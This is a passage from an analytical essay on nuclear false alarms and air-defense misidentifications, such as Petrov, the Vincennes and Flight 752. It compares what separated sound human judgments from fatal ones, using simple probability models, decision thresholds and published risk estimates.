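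The neuroscientist Moran Cerf gave a more dramatic account in The New World's *The brain and the bomb*. He said that more than 100 officials and experts tried the simulation at the Munich Security Conference in 2020 and that the vast majority launched, many within five minutes. If so, those who launched that quickly gave up most of the time in which other sensors might have contradicted the warning. But the Munich sessions were a public demonstration held before the researchers collected their data, so Cerf's account is weaker evidence than the study.

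Weiner and Kütt conclude, in a seminar abstract published by the Program on Science and Global Security, that a president facing an incoming strike may not decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. The observations can show how people behave under pressure, but not what caused the behavior. Measuring the effect of a warning about false alarms, for example, requires comparing launch rates between people who hear it and people who do not.

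The simulation shows that many people will take an irreversible step while they are still unsure. It ends without revealing what happens next, so a launch can't be classed as a false alarm or a correct response. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and she thought some chose an option just to end the experience. Volunteers could do that without killing anyone, though a real president might feel the same urge.

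The participants were not presidents, though some of the policy professionals may have been similar to presidential advisers. They had less preparation than a president should have, but perhaps not much less than presidents have had, since the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterward, with release set for December 2025. The transcripts should let other researchers check how people explained their choices.

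### Putting "don't launch" on the list

The simulation gave participants, who played the president, three options, all of them nuclear strikes. Participants could refuse them, but had to think of that themselves. Borger refused them and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed, which proved that the attack was real. He also arranged to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he was dead by then.

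Weiner later tested the effect of the list of options in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the survey listed that option than when it listed only strikes. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. The options offered in the virtual reality simulation may therefore partly explain why two-thirds of participants launched.

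Weiner argues that advisers should always present "don't launch" as prominently as the strikes. Her survey supports this, although its participants did not face a siren and a countdown. Under that pressure, people may be even less likely to think of an option that nobody has mentioned, or they may focus on the general's warning and ignore the added option. An experiment could test this by running the same simulation with and without a fourth sheet of paper presenting "don't launch".

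## What separated helpful judgments from harmful ones

Comparing the real cases shows which conditions the good judgments shared. The times in the table are estimates.

| Case | Machine's output | Correct? | What people expected | Did independent evidence reach the decider in time? | Time available | Default outcome (if the decider does nothing) | Danger to the decider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
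| NORAD, November 1979 | Over 200 submarine-launched missiles | No | No attack that day | Yes, from satellites and radars | About 15 minutes | No launch | If the attack was real | Officers dismissed it |
| American command posts, June 1980 | Changing counts, up to about 2,200 missiles | No | No attack that day | Yes, from satellites and radars | 15 to 30 minutes | No launch | If the attack was real | Bomber crews started engines, then officers dismissed it |
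| Korean Air Lines 007, September 1983 | An unidentified intruder | Yes | A spy plane | Partly: the pilot saw flashing lights | Minutes | The aircraft leaves | None | 269 killed |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Five missiles | No | A first strike would be massive | No, radar could not yet detect missiles | About 15 minutes until radar could | Superiors judge the alarm without him | If the attack was real | He reported it as false |
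| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code | Yes | An attack by an F-14 | No, the USS Sides did not voice its doubts | Under 4 minutes | No shot | Yes | 290 killed |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One rocket resembling a Trident | Yes, but ambiguous | No attack | Probably, from satellites | 5 or 6 minutes for the nearest bases | No launch | If the attack was real | Officers ended the alert |
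| Patriot and Tornado, March 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | No | Iraqi missiles | No | About 1 minute | Probably no shot | Yes | 2 killed |
| Patriot and F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | No | Iraqi missiles | No | Seconds | No shot until someone readied the launchers | Yes, for the battery | 1 killed |
| Flight 752, January 2020 | An aircraft coming from the southwest | No | American cruise missiles | No, the call failed | About 1 minute | No shot | Possibly | 176 killed |
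| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Two "unknown" tracks without an IFF reply | Incomplete | Houthi missiles | No | Not public | No shot | Yes | One jet lost, one narrowly missed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Parts for nuclear weapons | No | Not public | Yes, but late | Much longer | The boarding goes ahead | None for the analyst | Officials called it off |

Neither always trusting the machine nor always distrusting it would have worked in all these cases. Trusting it would have saved Iran Air Flight 655, but it would have led Petrov to confirm an attack, and it is roughly what the Patriot crews did. In November 1979, officers could not have used that rule to decide what to do, because one display showed 200 missiles while working radars showed none.

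A rule of trusting the human would have meant accepting Petrov's decision, but also those of the Vincennes's captain and the Iranian missile operator. Over Tehran, the machine and the operator were both wrong, because the display gave a false direction and the operator failed to notice that the target was an airliner.

A safe default did not protect the aircraft either. In nearly every shootdown in the table, the aircraft would have survived if the operators had done nothing, but they chose to fire. The question is why they thought they had to.

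### Skepticism of machines

Petrov knew that his satellite system was unreliable. The officers of Echo Battery held their fire on 15 supposed missiles the day after shooting down a Navy jet, because they no longer believed their screens. Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to trust the system, twice fired at friendly aircraft. These cases suggest that distrust of machines keeps operators from acting on false alarms.

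NORAD's officers rejected the 1979 attack warning because they believed the satellites and radars over the display, not because they distrusted machines. The Vincennes crew needed to put more trust in their main computer, which had the correct altitude and transponder code.

One warning, in 1962, came by telephone rather than from an automated system. Gervase Cowell, who headed the Moscow station of MI6, the British intelligence service, received two calls a minute apart, each with three short breaths. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, was to give this signal if a Soviet attack on the United States was imminent. Cowell decided on his own not to pass it on, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Soviet authorities had arrested Penkovsky the month before, so he was no longer a dependable source.

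Distrust helps only when it prompts someone to find a fault in the particular warning, as Petrov did with the reliability rating.

### Independent evidence

The value of a second source follows from the arithmetic of rare events. When attacks are much rarer than false warnings, the odds that a warning is true are approximately

$$\text{odds of attack} \approx \frac{b \times h}{f}$$

The odds that a warning reflects a real attack are about 1 in 1,100 if the base rate $b$ is one in a million, the chance $h$ that an attack triggers the warning is 0.9, and the chance $f$ of a false warning is one in a thousand. These figures are invented.

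Now suppose that a radar would have detected 95% of real attacks by this point, and it has detected nothing. Only 5% of attacks would leave it silent, so the odds fall to a twentieth of what they were:

$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.9}{0.001} \times 0.05 \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}$$

The calculation assumes that the radar is working and that its faults are unrelated to the satellite's. The result also depends on when operators check the radar. During the first minutes of Petrov's alarm, the lack of radar detections did not change the odds of a real attack.

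The explanation that independent evidence helped operators judge warnings correctly fits the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 very well, and probably the Norwegian rocket too. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the operator who shot down Flight 752 received no comparable evidence.

Petrov is the main exception, since he was right before contrary evidence could reach him. Such evidence is not enough if people explain it away, as the Soviet pilot did with the lights of Flight 007 and the Vincennes crew did with the civil transponder code. People also mistake a repeated error for independent confirmation, as the Patriot soldiers did when a second battery reported the same false missile.

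### Calm and hostile settings

All the shootdowns in the table happened during fighting, high alert or severe tension. Pitas and Lang report that the same was true of the American F-16 lost in December 2026, in what US Central Command called a "highly dynamic operating environment".

Tension should raise $b$, because attacks are more likely in a crisis. But it can also weaken the requirement for a second sensor. According to Bruce Blair's account, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already count as one positive sign, so a single false alarm from satellites or radars could be enough for high confidence.

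That gives tension a great deal of weight. Suppose the radar in the invented example also gives a false alarm on one quiet night in a thousand. A radar detection would then multiply the odds of an attack by 950 (0.95 divided by 0.001). A crisis would deserve the same weight only if it also multiplied those odds by 950.

Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. A failed radar would then have increased the officers' alarm, when they should have concluded only that they had lost a source of evidence.

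People have made cautious judgments even in hostile settings. Petrov made his in one of the worst years of the Cold War. Six weeks later, Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed launching nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the change. He advised his commander to keep watching but not to raise American readiness in response, according to Chatham House. The captain of the Sides, who was in the same waters as the Vincennes on the same morning, judged Flight 655 to be no threat.

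Shootdowns are linked to hostility partly because air-defense crews rarely have loaded weapons and permission to fire in calm times, so they have few chances to shoot anything down. Hostile settings also contain more real attacks. A crew that was no more ready to fire in wartime than in peacetime would make fewer false identifications, but it might miss a real attack, as the crew of the USS Stark did.

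### Time to decide

The crews who fired on the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Flight 752 had about a minute or less to decide. Alpha Battery, which had longer to examine a similar false track, did not fire.

Barrett and colleagues express the value of time in a formula. They assume that an ambiguous alarm takes $y$ minutes on average to resolve and that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when a decision window of $w$ minutes closes is then

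$$P(\text{unresolved}) = e^{-w/y}$$

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential curve. If alarms took five minutes to resolve on average, to use an invented figure, about 14% would still be unresolved after 10 minutes but fewer than 1% after 25. Barrett and colleagues used the curve to estimate what would happen if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Missiles would take longer to arrive, giving leaders longer to decide. The median estimate of the annual risk of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9% to 0.3%, although the number of false alarms stayed the same. They acknowledge that the curve is based more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

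Time alone does not explain the outcomes well. Petrov reached his judgment in less than five minutes, and Rogers had almost four. Soviet forces followed Flight 007 for two and a half hours before shooting it down. The report about the Chinese ship circulated long enough for commanders to plan an operation around it.

More time helps if it brings new evidence or if someone uses it to reconsider the existing evidence. The operator who fired on Flight 752 apparently did not reconsider his target in the 30 seconds between his two launches.

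### Personal danger

Captain Rogers, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of the Gettysburg all believed they were about to be hit. Petrov and NORAD's officers faced less immediate danger, which might have made it easier for them to doubt their warnings.

They would not have been safe in a real nuclear attack, however, because command centers are obvious targets. The larger difference is that launching missiles could not have saved them. Neither country could shoot down a large nuclear attack, so a launch would have been retaliation. Fear gives people a reason to act only when the action might remove the danger, and Rogers thought that firing would save his ship.

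Some cases do not fit this explanation. The Soviet pilot and his commanders were in no physical danger from Flight 007. They had reason to fear blame if the aircraft escaped again, but Petrov also risked blame for departing from his instructions. The captain of the Sides held his fire even though he thought he was looking at an F-14. Echo Battery's officers also held their fire when 15 missiles appeared on their screens.

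Fear is hard to separate from calculation here, because a frightened captain and a calm one who wants to protect his crew both have a reason to fire early. The Navy's experiments on stress did not settle the question.

### What waiting would have cost

A decision to act depends on the costs of both errors as well as the chance of an attack. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack is real, $F$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $M$ the cost of missing a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and holding back has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is therefore justified when

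$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

With 290 people on an airliner, $F$ is 290 lives. If a captain expects a missed attack to kill 400 sailors, roughly a cruiser's whole crew, the threshold is 290/690, or 0.42, so the captain could justify firing when an attack is slightly less likely than not. If the captain expects 37 deaths, as on the Stark, the threshold rises to 290/327, or 0.89, so the captain should be almost 90% sure before firing.

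This count leaves out a great deal:

- Sailors accept risks that airline passengers do not, so many people would not weigh their deaths equally.
- Firing may fail to stop an attacker, and an attacker may miss even if the ship holds its fire.
- Either mistake could lead to retaliation or a wider war, and a missed attack could also cost the ship.
- The captain may be able to wait another 20 seconds and learn more, while the formula allows only a choice between firing now and never firing.

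The count also assumes that an aircraft that isn't attacking must be a full airliner. An F-14 carries two people. If Rogers was certain the aircraft was an F-14 and unsure only whether it would attack, he would have put $F$ at 2. Even with only 37 sailors at risk, the threshold would have fallen from 0.89 to about 0.05. The wrong label therefore made an attack seem more likely and a mistaken shootdown seem less deadly.

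The same arithmetic helps show whether the last false report of "descending" mattered. In another invented example, Rogers starts with even odds of an attack. If an attacker is ten times as likely as an airliner to descend toward the ship, a report of descent raises $p$ to 0.91, above both thresholds. If an airliner is five times as likely as an attacker to climb, a correct report lowers $p$ to 0.17, below both. On these figures, the false report was decisive, as General Crist suspected.

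*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies a fuller model to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The model includes the costs of true, false and missed alerts, and allows an early warning to cost more than a late one. According to the paper, it cannot assess the accuracy of its input. No formula would have helped Rogers if someone had entered the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending.

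For nuclear forces, the threshold depends on the action. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, while waiting through a real attack would still leave submarines able to retaliate. If $F$ is 100 times $M$, a president should be 99% sure before launching. Starting bomber engines does little harm, and failing to start them could lose the bombers. If $M$ is 10,000 times $F$, the threshold is about one in 10,000. The earlier warning had a 1 in 1,100 chance of being real, which would justify starting the engines. Once the radar had detected nothing, the chance fell to 1 in 22,000, which would not. Strategic Air Command's crews could therefore reasonably run to their aircraft in June 1980 on evidence far too weak for a launch.

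The risk of waiting explains much of the contrast between the nuclear cases and the shootdowns. Petrov and the Russian officers of 1995 could wait several minutes without giving up retaliation, but a Patriot crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could not safely wait that long.

People decide whether to wait based on what they think they will lose by waiting. The Soviet commanders believed that waiting would let Flight 007 escape, although its escape would have harmed nobody. In a nuclear crisis, a leader is less willing to wait if he or she believes that missiles must launch before the enemy destroys them. Two leaders may face the same physical situation but have very different thresholds for acting because their war plans differ.

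### What the record leaves out

No recorded warning of a nuclear attack has turned out to be true. Officers have rejected many false warnings, but there is no evidence of how often they would make the disastrous mistake of rejecting a true one.

Air-defense histories have a different gap, because a mistake that a crew corrects before firing may be recorded only in a log, while the destruction of an airliner leads to an inquiry. The false missile tracks on Patriot screens in 2003 and the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted are exceptions that became public.

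The two gaps in the historical record exaggerate the difference between nuclear officers and air-defense crews. Suppose both groups recognize 99 of every 100 false alarms. Nuclear histories would contain mostly the false alarms that officers recognized, because missing one might start a war that few people would survive to write about. Air-defense histories would contain mostly the ones that crews missed. A reader would think the nuclear officers had much better judgment, even though the two groups were equally good.

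Secrecy makes the record even less complete. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues. Chatham House notes that much of the Able Archer material is still classified in both countries. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because four people spoke to a reporter.

Comparing crews within one event reduces these problems. The Vincennes and the Sides tracked the same aircraft, and the Echo and Alpha batteries saw similar false missiles on the same day. In both pairs, the people who held fire examined the target's height, speed or flight data. They also had more time or were in less immediate danger, so even these comparisons cannot isolate a single cause.

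### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war is one that a country starts because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. Barrett and colleagues estimated its probability with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. A false alarm has to occur, reach the leaders and persuade them to launch. In the model, this is more likely during a crisis because weaker evidence can then reach the leaders.

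The analysis used American records from 1977 to 1983, when the number of conferences to evaluate possible threats ranged from 43 to 255 a year and the number of threat assessment conferences was either zero or two. It assumed that the chance of a serious crisis was between zero and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of values from the ranges considered plausible.

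| Assumption about calm periods | Mean annual risk | Median annual risk | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would never launch on a false alarm | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range in the first row is 350 times the bottom. Much of the uncertainty comes from decisions that nobody has observed. To estimate the chance $p$ of something that has not happened in $n$ opportunities, Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The absence of the event then gives the distribution

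$$f(p) = (n+1)(1-p)^n$$

which has an average of $1/(n+2)$. They knew of one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching immediately, the Norwegian rocket. With $n = 1$, the average chance that leaders would launch in such a case is one in three. If Podvig is right to doubt that the alarm went that far, $n$ is zero and the average rises to one in two. So removing a near miss from the record makes leaders look more likely to launch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this method is better at giving a range than a single best estimate, and that its weakness is most obvious at this step.

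The years of peace do little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war, from 1975 to 2012, are enough to reject only an annual risk above about 8%. The chance of getting through those years without one was about 47% if the true annual risk was 2%, and about 72% if it was 0.9%, so the actual outcome would not be surprising in either case.

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, supports such methods because they can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet and reveal paths to it that people might overlook. Engineers already use them for nuclear power and spaceflight, but he warns that applying them to deterrence involves significant challenges. Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's estimate that the risk of nuclear war from all causes is about 1% a year. This is close to their median, but it is weak confirmation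 because their figure covers only one cause of war and they used Hellman's work to set the chance of a crisis.

### Safety or luck?

Scholars draw opposite conclusions from many of the same near misses. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested two theories of dangerous technology against the history of American nuclear weapons. High reliability theory holds that good organization, training and backup systems can make such technology extremely safe. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems with many interacting parts and little slack. Sagan found that the near misses fitted normal accident theory better.

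*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies normal accident theory to nuclear alert and launch systems, which it describes as "tightly coupled". In such a system, one event quickly sets off the next and leaves people little time to intervene. In June 1980, for example, a faulty chip sent bomber crews toward their aircraft within two minutes.

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful. He argues that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war, and that luck does not explain why. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, which draws on declassified documents and interviews, concludes instead that the world has been lucky.

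The dispute is partly about what counts as luck. If a careful officer stops a false alarm, Tertrais can count the officer as part of a safe system, but a critic can reply that the system was lucky to have that officer on duty. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) that policymakers and military leaders have long acknowledged luck but scholars have not accounted for it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he warns that overconfidence in people's control over nuclear weapons is dangerous.

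One way to compare these cases is to ask what would have happened if the person or device that stopped the alarm had failed. In November 1979, satellites, radars and officers at several command posts all gave reasons to reject the attack warning, so the outcome did not depend on any one of them. This supports Tertrais's view. It is less clear whether the outcome depended on Petrov, because the command centers above him might also have doubted the alarm, as Podvig believes they would have.

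Perroots's advice during Able Archer is better evidence of luck. A 1990 review for the president found that he had relied on "instinct, not informed guidance". He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known what he later learned about the Soviet alert. His good decision may have depended on not having that information, so it is a poor model for designing safeguards.

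James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, considers close calls a necessary but incomplete guide to future danger. He recommends re-examining old cases as new sources appear, as Podvig has done with the Norwegian rocket.
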